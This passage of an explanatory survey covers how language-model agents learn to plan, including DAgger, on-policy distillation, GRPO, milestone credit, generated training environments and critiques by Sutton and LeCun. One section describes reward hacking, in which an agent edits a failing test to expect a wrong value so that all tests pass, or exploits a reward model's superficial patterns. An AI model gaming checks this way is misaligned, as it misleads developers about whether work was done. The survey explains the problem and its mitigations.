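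*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced a remedy called DAgger. The learner attempts the task, the expert labels each situation the learner reached with the right action, and the learner trains on these labels before trying again. In the standard version, described in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026), the expert makes some of the moves at first and gradually hands over control. If the expert knows how to recover from the learner's mistakes, and the learner can learn from the expert's labels, errors no longer have to grow with the square of the task's length. But the expert has to be available throughout training, which is tedious for a person but easy for another model.

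### Grading the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation applies this idea to language models. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match another, the teacher. It is on-policy when the student trains on text that it generates during training. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues developed an early version for tasks such as translation and arithmetic. On arithmetic, it improved small students about 1.9 times as much as the usual distillation methods did.

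Men, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, who also compare the method with reinforcement learning in invented planning worlds, set out the objective for agents. The student attempts a task in K turns, writing Tₖ tokens in turn k, and training minimizes the average over such attempts of

L = Σₖ Σₜ D(pₖₜ ‖ qₖₜ)

At token t of turn k, pₖₜ is the student's probability distribution over the next token and qₖₜ is the teacher's, given exactly the same text so far. The divergence D between them is

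D(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

where v runs over all possible tokens. It is zero if the two distributions agree, and large if the student favors tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. For example, treat each first move with the three blocks as a single token. If the student gives "B onto C" a probability of 0.8 and "C to the table" 0.2, while the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.95, the divergence is 1.9. If the student reverses its preference, to 0.2 and 0.8, it falls to 0.14.

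The important difference from supervised fine-tuning is that the student learns how to continue its own attempts, and so learns from situations it reaches itself rather than those the teacher reached. If it puts B onto C, the teacher's probabilities show that this was a bad move and then, from the resulting pile, that B should come off again. The student learns this correction because it made the mistake. As it improves, it reaches different situations, and what it learns changes accordingly.

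*On-Policy Distillation*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compares imitation to watching a grandmaster play chess, reinforcement learning to playing without a coach and learning only who won, and on-policy distillation to playing with a coach who grades every move. The teacher model computes the probability it would have assigned to each token in the student's attempt, in a single pass and without generating any text itself.

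Thinking Machines Lab gives an example in which a student model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and overlooks that the ice melts. The teacher model penalizes the phrases where the reasoning first goes wrong, but hardly penalizes the wrong final answer, since it follows from the text before it. A reward based only on the final answer could not have shown where the mistake occurred.

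Such detailed feedback can greatly reduce the processor time that training takes. Thinking Machines Lab quotes results from the developers of Qwen3, in which a student scored 55% on a set of competition mathematics problems after imitating a teacher's answers. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time. Using on-policy distillation instead raised it from 55% to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. Thinking Machines Lab obtained a similar result in its own experiment, where the score rose from 60% to 70%, and *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) counts this as independent confirmation. These results are for mathematics, where the student only writes text and doesn't act on anything outside it.

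The savings are also smaller if a suitable teacher doesn't exist yet. Song and Zheng describe a comparison in which developers combined several specialist models into one student. The distillation cost less than a fifth as much as training by reinforcement learning in each domain, but the total was 14–19% higher than for reinforcement learning once it included training the specialists.

### Where the teacher's guidance fails

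A teacher is useful only if its guidance is right for the student's situation, and Song and Zheng point out that even a capable teacher can give misleading guidance after the student has made an error. If the student has written that A is clear when C is still on top of it, the teacher may continue from the false statement instead of correcting it, and the objective would then reward the student for agreeing with the teacher.

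To save compute, some versions of the method compare probabilities only for the token the student wrote. This can discourage "B onto C" without indicating what to do instead, especially if the student almost never generates the better move. Agarwal and colleagues and Thinking Machines Lab therefore started with students that had already learned from fixed examples. On-policy distillation thus usually follows training on ordinary demonstrations rather than replacing it.

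Training agents this way is harder because the teacher must judge each action by what the student could see at the time. If the harness replaced earlier notes with a summary, a teacher that reads the full notes may penalize a choice that was sensible given the summary. Developers also have to keep tool results in the text but train only on what the student wrote.

Developers training their strongest model may have no better model to use as its teacher. Song and Zheng describe a method in which the teacher is a copy of the student that is also given a solution, a demonstration or feedback on the student's attempt. The copy can often recognize mistakes that the student missed, and the student learns to choose as the copy would. This method doesn't require a stronger model, but it still requires a source for that extra information.

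## The view that planning is learned from rewards

A fifth group of researchers favors reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error how to reach a goal. Training requires only a test of whether an attempt succeeded, without an expert to copy or a teacher to grade each token. They think a model becomes goal-directed when training rewards it for reaching goals. Pretraining gives the model enough knowledge to succeed occasionally at first, so that there are successes to reward.

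In *Kimi Researcher*, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI argues that demonstrations fit particular versions of particular tools, so a model that imitates them performs badly when the tools change. With reinforcement learning, a single model tries many strategies and learns planning, perception and tool use together, without a hand-written workflow.

Training on rewards would fill two gaps that next-token prediction leaves. The training objective depends on whether the model reached the goal, and the training data shows the results of the model's own choices. But the model receives rewards only during training, so in use it acts on whatever tendencies they have left in its weights.

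### From rewards to weights

Suppose an attempt with trajectory τ earns a reward R(τ), such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, set out the standard objective for a policy π with weights θ. It is the average reward over the trajectories that the policy produces:

J(θ) = E[R(τ)]

Training raises J through many small changes to the weights:

θ_new = θ_old + α ∇J(θ),  where ∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) Σₖ ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ) ]

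The second expression is the policy gradient. The term ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ) is the direction in which changing the weights makes action aₖ more likely in state sₖ, and α sets the size of each step. Each update therefore makes the actions in a trajectory more likely, in proportion to the trajectory's reward. The formula doesn't require a world model, because trying an action in the environment reveals its effect.

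In this basic form, attempts with a reward of 0 have no direct effect, and an estimate from a few attempts is very noisy. Most methods therefore judge each attempt against a baseline, which is an estimate of the reward one would expect. In 2024, DeepSeek researchers introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which takes its baseline from other attempts at the same task:

1. The model attempts the same task G times.
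2. A program or a judge model gives each attempt i a reward Rᵢ.
3. The attempt's advantage is Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / std, where mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the G rewards.
4. Training makes every token the model wrote in attempt i more likely if Âᵢ is positive, and less likely if it is negative. It skips the text that came from tools.
5. A limit keeps any one round from changing the model too much. The updated model then makes new attempts.

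The limit works through the ratio ρ between a token's new probability and its probability before the update. Training maximizes the average of

min( ρ Âᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂) Âᵢ )

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the given range with the nearest value inside it. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained their model GLM-5 with G = 32, ε₁ = 0.2 and ε₂ = 0.28. Once a token in a good attempt has become 28% more likely, or one in a bad attempt 20% less likely, that attempt stops pushing it further.

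### Four attempts with three blocks

The earlier three-block task starts with C on A and B on the table, and the goal is a tower of A on B on C. In this invented example, the model makes four attempts and one succeeds.

| Attempt | Moves | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C to the table, B onto C, A onto B | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | B onto C, B to the table, B onto C | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | C to the table, A onto B | 0 | −0.58 |
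| 4 | C onto B, C to the table | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each failure has one of −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. The first moves "B onto C" and "C onto B" become less likely. Attempt 1 raises the probability of starting with "C to the table" more than attempt 3 lowers it, so that move becomes more likely, even though the model was never given the right first move.

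If all four attempts fail, or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from them, even if some of the failed attempts came close to succeeding.

This is why a model's starting knowledge matters. A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a task has a 97% chance of at least one success in a group of 32 attempts. The chance falls to 28% at a success rate of 1%, and to 0.3% at a success rate of 0.01%. A network that wrote random tokens would hardly ever produce a legal move, let alone a plan. Developers also consider success rates when they choose tasks. For GLM-5's training in mathematics and science, they kept problems that their previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models could.

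The public turning point for this approach was DeepSeek's release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 but said little about the method. DeepSeek published R1's weights and described how it had used GRPO with rewards for correct answers, mainly in mathematics and programming. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned to write long chains of thought without first imitating demonstrations of reasoning.

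For a mathematics problem, though, the model writes its reasoning and answer in a single turn, and nothing outside the text changes. An agent might take dozens of actions and receive dozens of results before it gets any signal of whether it has succeeded.

### One reward for dozens of actions

GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. In the example above, attempt 3 began with the right move, but training on it still made that move less likely because the next move was a mistake. When a task takes only two or three moves, the successful attempt easily outweighs this effect. Longer tasks offer many more chances for a later mistake to count against good early moves.

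In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in the household tasks of ALFWorld. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with GRPO, completed 76.7% of tasks that needed at most four steps, but only 53.5% of those that needed more than seven. At the worst point in training, over 40% of the actions that recurred in identical situations received a positive advantage in some attempts and a negative one in others. Between 39% and 47% of attempts completed part of the task but received no reward because they failed at the end.

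GRPO's baseline also becomes less accurate as a task goes on. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, point out that it estimates the chance of success from the start of the task, while the real chance changes with every result. For example, the chance rises sharply when an agent finds the right web page and falls sharply when its search fails. In their test on search tasks, the gap between the baseline and the real chance grew as they allowed more turns. They argue that in extreme cases, such a baseline can make the estimates noisier than using no baseline.

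An older method, PPO, avoids this by training a second network, called a critic, to estimate the value of each state. This makes training more stable but slower at first, because the critic's estimates are poor until it has learned from enough attempts. Other proposed remedies change how training divides the credit, the attempts themselves, or the part of the agent that learns.

### Short attempts first

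Xi and colleagues limit the number of turns an agent can take early in training and raise the limit in stages. The agent first has to master simple tasks and basic skills, and the higher limits then let it explore, correct itself and attempt harder tasks. They argue that training is more likely to collapse suddenly if the agent is allowed long attempts from the beginning.

They tested this without first training the models on demonstrations, using web navigation, information searches, games, household tasks and science experiments. Open models such as Qwen2.5-7B improved by 33.65 points on average and matched or beat commercial models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 27 tasks. Reinforcement learning can therefore do a lot for a small model that practices in the right environments. But the gain comes from the whole training scheme, and the growing limit on turns accounts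 for only part of it. The method also needs some tasks that are short enough to finish early in training, because a task that takes twenty turns produces only failures while the limit is ten.

### Credit for milestones

Wang and colleagues instead reward progress within an attempt. Their method, BEACON, divides each trajectory wherever the environment shows that the agent has completed part of the task, such as picking up the right object or heating it. If the agent reaches a milestone at step tₖ, an action at an earlier step t in the same segment gets the credit

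rₜ = R_ms γ^(tₖ − t)

R_ms is the reward for a milestone, and γ is 0.95, so actions closer to the milestone get more. BEACON then compares this credit only with that of other attempts that reached the same milestone, which gives a second advantage for each action. The total is

Â = Â_attempt + λ Â_segment

The first term is GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt, and λ is 1. A failure late in the task can still lower the first term, but it no longer affects the second term for actions in earlier segments.

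The table shows success rates in ALFWorld for models of two sizes, which Wang and colleagues trained with the same settings for both methods.

| Steps needed | 1.5B, GRPO | 1.5B, BEACON | 7B, GRPO | 7B, BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 | 76.7% | 96.8% | 84.1% | 95.1% |
| 5 to 7 | 73.9% | 87.0% | 79.7% | 94.9% |
| More than 7 | 53.5% | 92.9% | 64.7% | 90.0% |

The gain is largest on the longest tasks, as one would expect if the division of credit was the problem. GiGPO, an alternative to milestones, compares actions taken from the same state in different attempts. It brought the smaller model to 79.5% on the longest tasks.

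Across all ALFWorld tasks, the smaller model scored 91.4% when trained on its own attempts with BEACON, compared with 43% after supervised fine-tuning on perfect demonstrations. This is one of the clearest results in favor of learning from rewards.

The method requires well-chosen milestones. In the three-block task, "B is on C" is a poor milestone even though it is half the goal, because the bad first move reaches it immediately, while the correct plan takes two moves to reach it. BEACON assumes that what happens after a milestone depends mostly on the parts of the task that remain. Here the same part remains either way, but the goal is one move away under the correct plan and four moves away after the bad first move. "A is clear" would be a better milestone, but choosing it requires some understanding of the solution.

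### Looking back from successes

Jiang and colleagues' method, Hindsight Policy Optimization, estimates which actions were useful by comparing them with actions from successful attempts. Exact matches would be rare because a model can word the same request in many ways, so the method converts each action and its situation into a list of numbers that represents their meaning. Two differently worded searches for the name of the US president get similar lists.

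The method then looks for a scoring function v that makes

E_success[v] − E_current[v]

as large as possible. The first term is the average score of actions from successful attempts, and the second is the average for the model's current attempts. Similar actions must have similar scores. An action thus scores well if it resembles what successful attempts contain more than what attempts contain in general. Training adds this score to the usual comparison of whole attempts.

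In tests on several long tasks, this made training less noisy and more stable. The model could learn from the scores even without a reward for the final outcome. A variant uses successful attempts collected before training, which helps if the model rarely succeeds at first.

Unlike BEACON, this method doesn't require the environment to report milestones, but it depends on how well the numbers distinguish actions with different effects. "B onto C" and "C onto B" use the same words, and if the conversion gave them similar numbers, a bad move would get some of the credit for a good one.

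### More helpful environments

*Environments as Scaffold* (Yuan, Jin and Cao, 2026) keeps the usual division of credit but changes the information the agent receives from the environment. In the first half of training, the agent sometimes receives a hint early in an attempt about a useful action, such as entering the laboratory to look for equipment. In the second half, it sometimes receives extra information later in the attempt, such as how much of the task is complete. Hints about actions help an agent succeed for the first time early in training, while extra information is more useful once the agent can act on it.

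Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters with GRPO and two related methods, then tested them in the ordinary environments, without hints. Training with hints raised the average score by 2.8 points over ordinary reinforcement learning. On the science experiments in SciWorld, hints helped in all six combinations of model and method, by 1.6 to 7.0 points. For the smaller model with GRPO, ordinary training raised the success rate from 3.9% to 28.9%, and training with hints raised it to 34.4%, so most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself. The scores are the best that each model reached at any point in training, so small differences mean little.

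The results on a test of tool use were more mixed. One model's score fell from 41% to 34% on requests that left out necessary information. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the hints taught it to carry on when it should have asked a question. The hints also had to be consistent across a group of attempts, because GRPO compares attempts with one another, and an attempt that gets more help than the rest can look better than it is.

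### Training only the planner

An agent with a good plan can still fail by clicking the wrong button. *Planner Matters!* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the work among three models. A planner sets the next subgoal, an actor carries it out, and a memory manager supplies notes from earlier tasks. Enlarging the planner alone helped most, and enlarging the memory manager alone helped least.

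They then trained the planner with GRPO on 320 website tasks and left the other two models unchanged. A larger model scored each complete attempt 1, 3 or 5. The table shows average success rates over nine groups of web tasks.

| Agent | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no further training | 7.9% | 12.5% |
| One model, reinforcement learning | 21.1% | 26.1% |
| Three models, no further training | 12.4% | 27.4% |
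| Three models, only the planner trained | 24.0% | 35.1% |

With the 7-billion-parameter model, dividing the work helped about as much as training did, and doing both worked best. Training the planner added about 10 points on the four websites used in training and about 6 on the five other groups of tasks, so some of what it learned carried over.

Milestones have the strongest evidence of these remedies, because Wang and colleagues isolated their effect and found it where their explanation predicted. Training only the planner addresses a different problem by reducing the number of decisions that share the reward. However, every decision by the planner still gets the same score, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The actor's mistakes also count against the plan.

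### Earning the reward without doing the task

The judge in Wu and colleagues' experiment illustrates a general weakness of the approach. Training favors whatever scores high, and an attempt can score high just by looking convincing.

An agent can sometimes pass even a precise test without fixing the fault. In the earlier example of a failing invoice test, the agent found that the tax rate was 0 and corrected it, but it could have changed the test to expect $100 instead. All 212 tests would have passed, and a reward based on passing them would have been just as high. Reinforcement learning would then make such edits more likely in future. Developers can prevent this by restoring the original tests before scoring, but only if they anticipate the problem.

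The last stage of GLM-5's reinforcement learning, which covers general requests, uses three kinds of reward. Fixed rules are precise but apply only to what a rule can express. Networks trained to output a score give steady results, but the model can learn to exploit superficial patterns that they score highly. Language models that write out an assessment are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more. Combining the three makes the reward harder to exploit because a trick that works on one may fail on the others, though a trick could still work on all three.

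Proponents of reinforcement learning can reply that demonstrations may contain bad behavior too, but a developer can inspect demonstrations before training. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can produce behavior that nobody has seen or thought of, which explains both its successes and its failures.

### Practicing on invented planning problems

Many of the plans people want are hard to check automatically. Developers can instead create problems that come with a way to check the answers. In *PlanningBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on such problems improves planning on other problems.

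The problems were based on more than 30 kinds of real planning task, such as assigning staff to shifts, routing deliveries and allocating emergency supplies. One language model wrote a problem and a checklist for its solution. A second tried to solve it, and a third checked the answer. If the second model succeeded, the first wrote a version with more demanding constraints. People then reviewed the problems and corrected or removed faulty ones. Where possible, the problems had a clearly defined best solution.

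Zhao and colleagues used GRPO to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 300 of these problems. For comparison, they trained the same model on a similar number of problems that people had written from scratch. The first two columns of figures show how often the model's plans met every requirement on two travel-planning benchmarks. The third shows its average score on three tests of following complicated instructions.

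| Training problems | ChinaTravel | TravelPlanner | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.9% | 28.9% | 38.7% |
| Written by people | 52.4% | 33.9% | 41.8% |
| Generated by PlanningBench | 58.4% | 46.9% | 45.8% |

The gains on the instruction tests are more interesting than those on the travel benchmarks, because the training problems included travel. The instruction tests require a model to satisfy many conditions at once but don't involve schedules or routes, and practice at planning seems to have improved this more general skill. However, the evidence comes from one model and from problems that state all the necessary information at the start. It doesn't show that the same practice would help an agent that has to discover facts and recover from mistakes over many turns.

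The quality of the checks made a large difference. An early batch of about 1,000 generated problems brought no clear gains and made the model worse at following instructions. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the checks were too permissive and the best solutions too loosely defined, so the model could earn rewards for meeting some requirements without learning to combine them all. A later comparison supports this explanation: generated problems with less clearly defined best solutions raised the instruction score by only 0.8 points, while those with more clearly defined solutions raised it by 7.1.

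This limits where the approach can work. A staff roster can have a provably best solution, but a family holiday or a research program usually can't. Developers can use a judge model for such tasks, but its score is less certain and gives the model being trained more to exploit. Reinforcement learning may still improve planning on hard-to-check tasks if skills carry over from easy-to-check ones. The instruction tests offer some support for this, but those tests also have fairly clear answers.

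### Tools, environments and rewards at scale

Developers now combine these elements on a very large scale. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes an early example, a model that learned from both real and synthetic environments. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, gives a fuller account, covering a model with 560 billion parameters.

Meituan's team trained its model on long records of tool use before starting reinforcement learning, because it found that a model with no experience of tools explores too inefficiently. It also found very few such records in ordinary text, so it created them. It made some by rewriting tutorials and instructions as sequences of tool calls. Others came from programs that could execute the calls and confirm the result.

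The team also created examples to teach planning. Some showed a complex goal broken into parts, along with the right first action. For others, the team took a complete trajectory, added alternative actions at each step, and trained the model to reason about which to choose. The model learned from demonstrations first and then from rewards.

The next stage required thousands of environments, which the team generated automatically:

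1. From a description of a subject area, the system designs a set of tools and the databases they use.
2. It writes the code, runs tests on it and has a separate agent fix errors. More than 95% of designs end up as working tools.
3. It maps which tools depend on others. In a shop, for example, a refund tool might need an order number that only a search tool can provide.
4. It picks a chain of tools and fills the databases with data that makes the chain work.
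5. It writes a task that the chain can solve, a profile for a simulated user, and criteria for judging the result.

Every task has a solution because the system starts from a working chain. The criteria go through several rounds of checks so that they accept other valid solutions and reject incomplete ones. These environments run actual code, so they avoid the drift that occurs when a language model predicts every result.

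The collection covered more than 20 subject areas, each with over 60 tools. Training used more than 10,000 environments, with up to 32,000 copies running at once. The team also added imperfections like those of real tools and users, and gradually increased them. It trained separate expert models for different areas, then merged them into one.

The finished model scored 88.2% on τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, and 73.1% on BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. These were the best results for an open model at the time. On VitaBench, another test of tool use, it scored only 29.3%. The training recipe as a whole works well on some kinds of task, but these scores can't be used to tell how much the rewards contributed. Training on artificially created records of tool use had already improved the model's τ²-Bench results before reinforcement learning began.

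### The cost of practice

Such training takes a lot of processor time. An attempt at a mathematics problem ends when the model stops writing, but an agent also has to wait for programs to run and pages to load. If training waits for the slowest attempt in each batch, many processors sit idle. To avoid this, GLM-5's developers let the model keep generating attempts while another part of the system updates the weights. Some attempts then come from a slightly outdated version of the model, so training has to limit their influence. Training for one purpose can also weaken skills learned at an earlier stage, and GLM-5's developers restored those skills with a final round of on-policy distillation.

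The environments also take work. Xi and colleagues had to fix memory leaks that built up over long runs in two of their environments, and restore simulated websites to their original state after every attempt. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, reports that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 using 51 million sandboxes, which are virtual computers where an agent can run programs without affecting anything else.

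Zhao and colleagues achieved useful gains with 300 problems, and Wu and colleagues with 320 tasks, so this much practice isn't always necessary. But each reward takes more agent time to obtain as tasks get longer. If one attempt takes ten hours, a group of 32 takes 320 hours of agent time, and with a single reward at the end of each attempt, GRPO has only 32 rewards to learn from.

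## The view that text prediction is the wrong starting point

A sixth group thinks reinforcement learning should not start from a pretrained language model, as it usually does. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, wants systems to learn from their own experience instead of human text. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for recognizing images, thinks words are the wrong thing to predict. Some philosophers go further and deny that a language model can be an agent.

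### No goal and no ground truth

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton argues that a system is intelligent only if it can achieve goals, and that a real goal involves changing the world. He thinks next-token prediction doesn't qualify, because the prediction has no influence on which token comes next. He also argues that a language model has no ground truth. An agent that predicts what will happen can wait and see whether it was right, but a language model learns what a person would say and can't find out from a conversation what it should have said. Sutton concludes that pretraining can't even supply prior knowledge, since prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth and this kind of training doesn't define what is true.

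Silver and Sutton (2025) make a milder case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. (David Silver led the development of AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players.) They grant that imitating people has produced systems that can do a very wide range of things, but argue that imitation probably can't take a system far beyond what people already know. For example, an agent that learned from human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. People got past such ideas only by testing them against the world.

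They therefore want rewards based on the measured consequences of an agent's actions. A cake recipe, for example, would be judged by people who had eaten the cake rather than by an expert guessing from the recipe. The agent would also learn a world model from its experience and use the model to plan. A health assistant could predict how recommending a gym or a podcast would affect a user's sleep and heart rate, and compare the two. It would then correct the model using the real measurements.

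Patel replied that a language model trained to solve Olympiad problems seems to have a goal. Sutton agreed that such a model can have the goal of finding a proof. But he considers mathematics a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of a mathematical step, whereas it has to learn the consequences of an action in the physical world.

Language models trained as agents now learn from consequences outside mathematics too. Wang and colleagues' agents improved by acting in simulated households, and Lu and colleagues' learned to predict the web pages that followed their clicks. During such training, the model has a goal and receives feedback on whether it succeeded. Sutton's later statements are compatible with this. In a speech reported in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he describes discovery as producing variations,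 evaluating them and keeping the good ones. He says "ordinary" generative AI lacks the evaluation, but he counts Anthropic's Claude Code, which runs on a language model, among the systems capable of true discovery. His argument about goals is therefore strong against a model that has only been pretrained, but much weaker against one that has also learned from rewards.

Sutton's evidence that text is a bad starting point is mainly historical. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that AI methods that improve with more computation eventually outperform those built on human knowledge. He told Patel that starting with human knowledge doesn't have to be harmful, but that in practice researchers have become attached to it. Yet one of Silver and Sutton's own examples of learning from experience, the theorem-proving program AlphaProof, started with about 100,000 human-written proofs before it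 generated 100 million more.

### Learning that stops at release

Sutton's other complaint is that a language model's weights stay fixed once people start using it. In July 2026 he left John Carmack's AI company, Keen, to start his own laboratory, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. He and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, explain their reasons in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains many other agents. An agent can therefore only approximate the world, and has to keep adjusting its approximations to the part it is in.

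On this view, developers can't prepare an agent for everything in advance. Sutton calls the use of synthetic data "a big mistake", because a program that generates data describes a much smaller world than the real one. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. Experts would have to work out what data the drone needed before anyone could generate it. The same criticism applies to the thousands of environments that Meituan generated for its model, although an agent may still learn skills in them that work elsewhere.

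A language model can also adapt without changing its weights. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played unfamiliar games, it chose which notes to carry forward and used them to track objects, rules and unfinished plans. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it built useful working models of the games' mechanics. This is hard to reconcile with Sutton's claim to Patel that language models don't change when something unexpected happens.

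Javed accepts that new context can change what a model does next, but he thinks some kinds of learning require new weights. People who lose their sense of where their limbs are can't walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. Notes may be enough for the rules of a game, but it is much less clear that they could replace such a skill.

Javed doesn't mind how much pretraining developers do, but he objects that the learning then stops. He says the coding company Cursor already updates the weights of its autocomplete model using data from its users, though he considers it inefficient to pool everyone's data when one person wants to teach the model something specific. The most convincing part of the case is therefore a reason to keep training language models after release rather than to abandon them.

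Sutton's own design, OaK (for "options and knowledge"), does start without human text. His talk *The Oak Architecture* describes how the agent would build up its abilities:

1. It constructs features that describe its experience.
2. It sets itself the task of bringing about a particular feature.
3. It learns an option, which is a way of acting that accomplishes this task.
4. It learns a model of what happens when it uses the option.
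5. It plans with these models, so that one step of a plan can stand for many small actions.

Sutton admits that nobody can build OaK yet, according to a Chinese news report on another of his talks (Hu, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*). The design depends on networks that can keep learning reliably, but current ones tend to overwrite old knowledge or lose the ability to learn. So there is no working version to compare with agents built on language models.

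### Predicting states instead of words

LeCun has argued in talks that generating text one token at a time is inherently unreliable. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking an answer outside the set of acceptable ones, and that the model can't get back. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still acceptable is then

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 37% after 1,000 tokens and less than 1% after 5,000.

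The formula is correct, but its assumptions don't fit a reasoning model, which can notice a mistake in its chain of thought and try something else. If every extra token only added risk, long chains of thought should have made models worse at planning, but o1-preview did far better with them than earlier models did without them. The argument is stronger for mistakes that the model doesn't notice, and for actions it can't undo. For example, noticing a mistake doesn't help if the model has already deleted the only copy of a file.

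In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun argued that an agent should predict abstract states of the world. A video of a street contains many details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of every leaf, and most of them don't matter for crossing the road. An encoder can turn each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, that leaves out much of this detail. A second network then predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Text world models also predict the results of actions, but they have to do so in words.

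To plan, the agent encodes what it sees now, o₀, and an image of the goal, o_g. It then predicts the results of a sequence of N actions, one after another:

z₀ = E(o₀),  z_g = E(o_g),  ẑ₀ = z₀,  ẑₖ₊₁ = h(ẑₖ, aₖ)

E is the encoder, h is the predictor, and ẑₖ is the predicted state after k actions. The agent chooses the actions that bring the final prediction closest to the goal:

minimize ‖ẑ_N − z_g‖² over a₀, …, a_N₋₁

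With the three blocks, the goal could be a photograph of the finished tower. A planner would try different sequences of hand movements in the model and choose the one whose predicted result best matched the photograph's encoding.

### When the nearest state is the wrong one

In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) tested this method with LeWorldModel, which LeCun and colleagues introduced in 2026. They used three simulated tasks in which the agent sees only images. In TwoRoom, the agent has to reach a point that may be on the other side of a wall. In Reacher, it has to bend a jointed arm into a given position, and in Cube, it has to move a cube with a robot arm.

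The standard planner in these tests, the cross-entropy method, samples many action sequences, keeps the ones with the best predicted results and samples new sequences similar to them. It tries 9,000 sequences per decision. Sommer and Schilling ran it with the distance formula above, and then with a network that estimates how many steps remain to the goal. Their planner, RP1, uses the same estimate but has learned to improve a plan, so it needs only 9 predicted sequences per decision.

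| Task | Standard planner, distance | Standard planner, estimated steps | RP1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, goal 25 steps away | 84.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| TwoRoom, goal 100 steps away | 13.3% | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Reacher, looser tolerance | 98.7% | 88.0% | 100.0% |
| Cube, goal 25 steps away | 74.0% | 80.0% | 92.7% |
| Cube, goal 100 steps away | 58.0% | 77.7% | 85.3% |

The Cube scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent that does nothing succeeds 56.0% of the time on the nearer goals and 45.3% on the farther ones. Even so, RP1 clearly plans well using predictions that contain no words.

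The results for TwoRoom show a weakness in LeCun's formula. The planners look only 25 steps ahead, so when the goal is distant they have to evaluate unfinished routes. A spot beside the wall may be very close to a goal on the other side, but the agent has to go through the door to reach it. The same difficulty arises with the three blocks, where the move that seems to make the most progress is the worst one.

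Sommer and Schilling prove that better prediction alone wouldn't solve this. Multiplying one coordinate of every latent state by 100 and adjusting the predictor to match leaves the predictions exactly as accurate, but a different goal may appear closer. Distance is also the same in both directions, while an action such as breaking a glass can't be reversed. The agent therefore has to learn separately how hard it is to get from one state to another. In Reacher, however, the simple distance worked better with the standard planner.

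A planner can exploit a latent model's mistakes, as it can with text predictions. In Cube, LeWorldModel sometimes predicted that the cube would stick to the arm even though the gripper had missed it, and RP1 chose plans that relied on this. Sommer and Schilling collected the failed attempts, trained the world model on them and then retrained the planner. Success on the nearer goals rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWorldModel, and from 85.3% to 93.3% with another world model, PLDM. This supports Sutton's point that an agent should correct its model from experience. But Sommer and Schilling trained a separate world model for each task, so the results don't show that latent models can match the breadth of a language model.

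### Language models at the controls

LeCun has also doubted that language models understand causes and physical processes well enough to control a robot. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) thinks the newest models are starting to overcome this limitation. Anthropic found that language models can complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervise a controller already trained to move the robot. A strong version of LeCun's claim, that models built on text prediction can't control robots at all, is therefore no longer tenable.

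A weaker version of this view still has good support. Isola notes that robots run by language models remain far less capable than dedicated systems, partly because the models are slow and send their commands over the internet. In Anthropic's tests, language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, and they couldn't control humanoid robots without a pretrained controller. The models Isola describes also process images, so their success doesn't show that a model can learn enough about the physical world from text alone.

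Anthropic's result suggests that a language model could choose what to do while a system trained on movement works out how to do it. That system could be a latent world model. Silver and Sutton also allow that a language model could select actions during planning or simulate their results.

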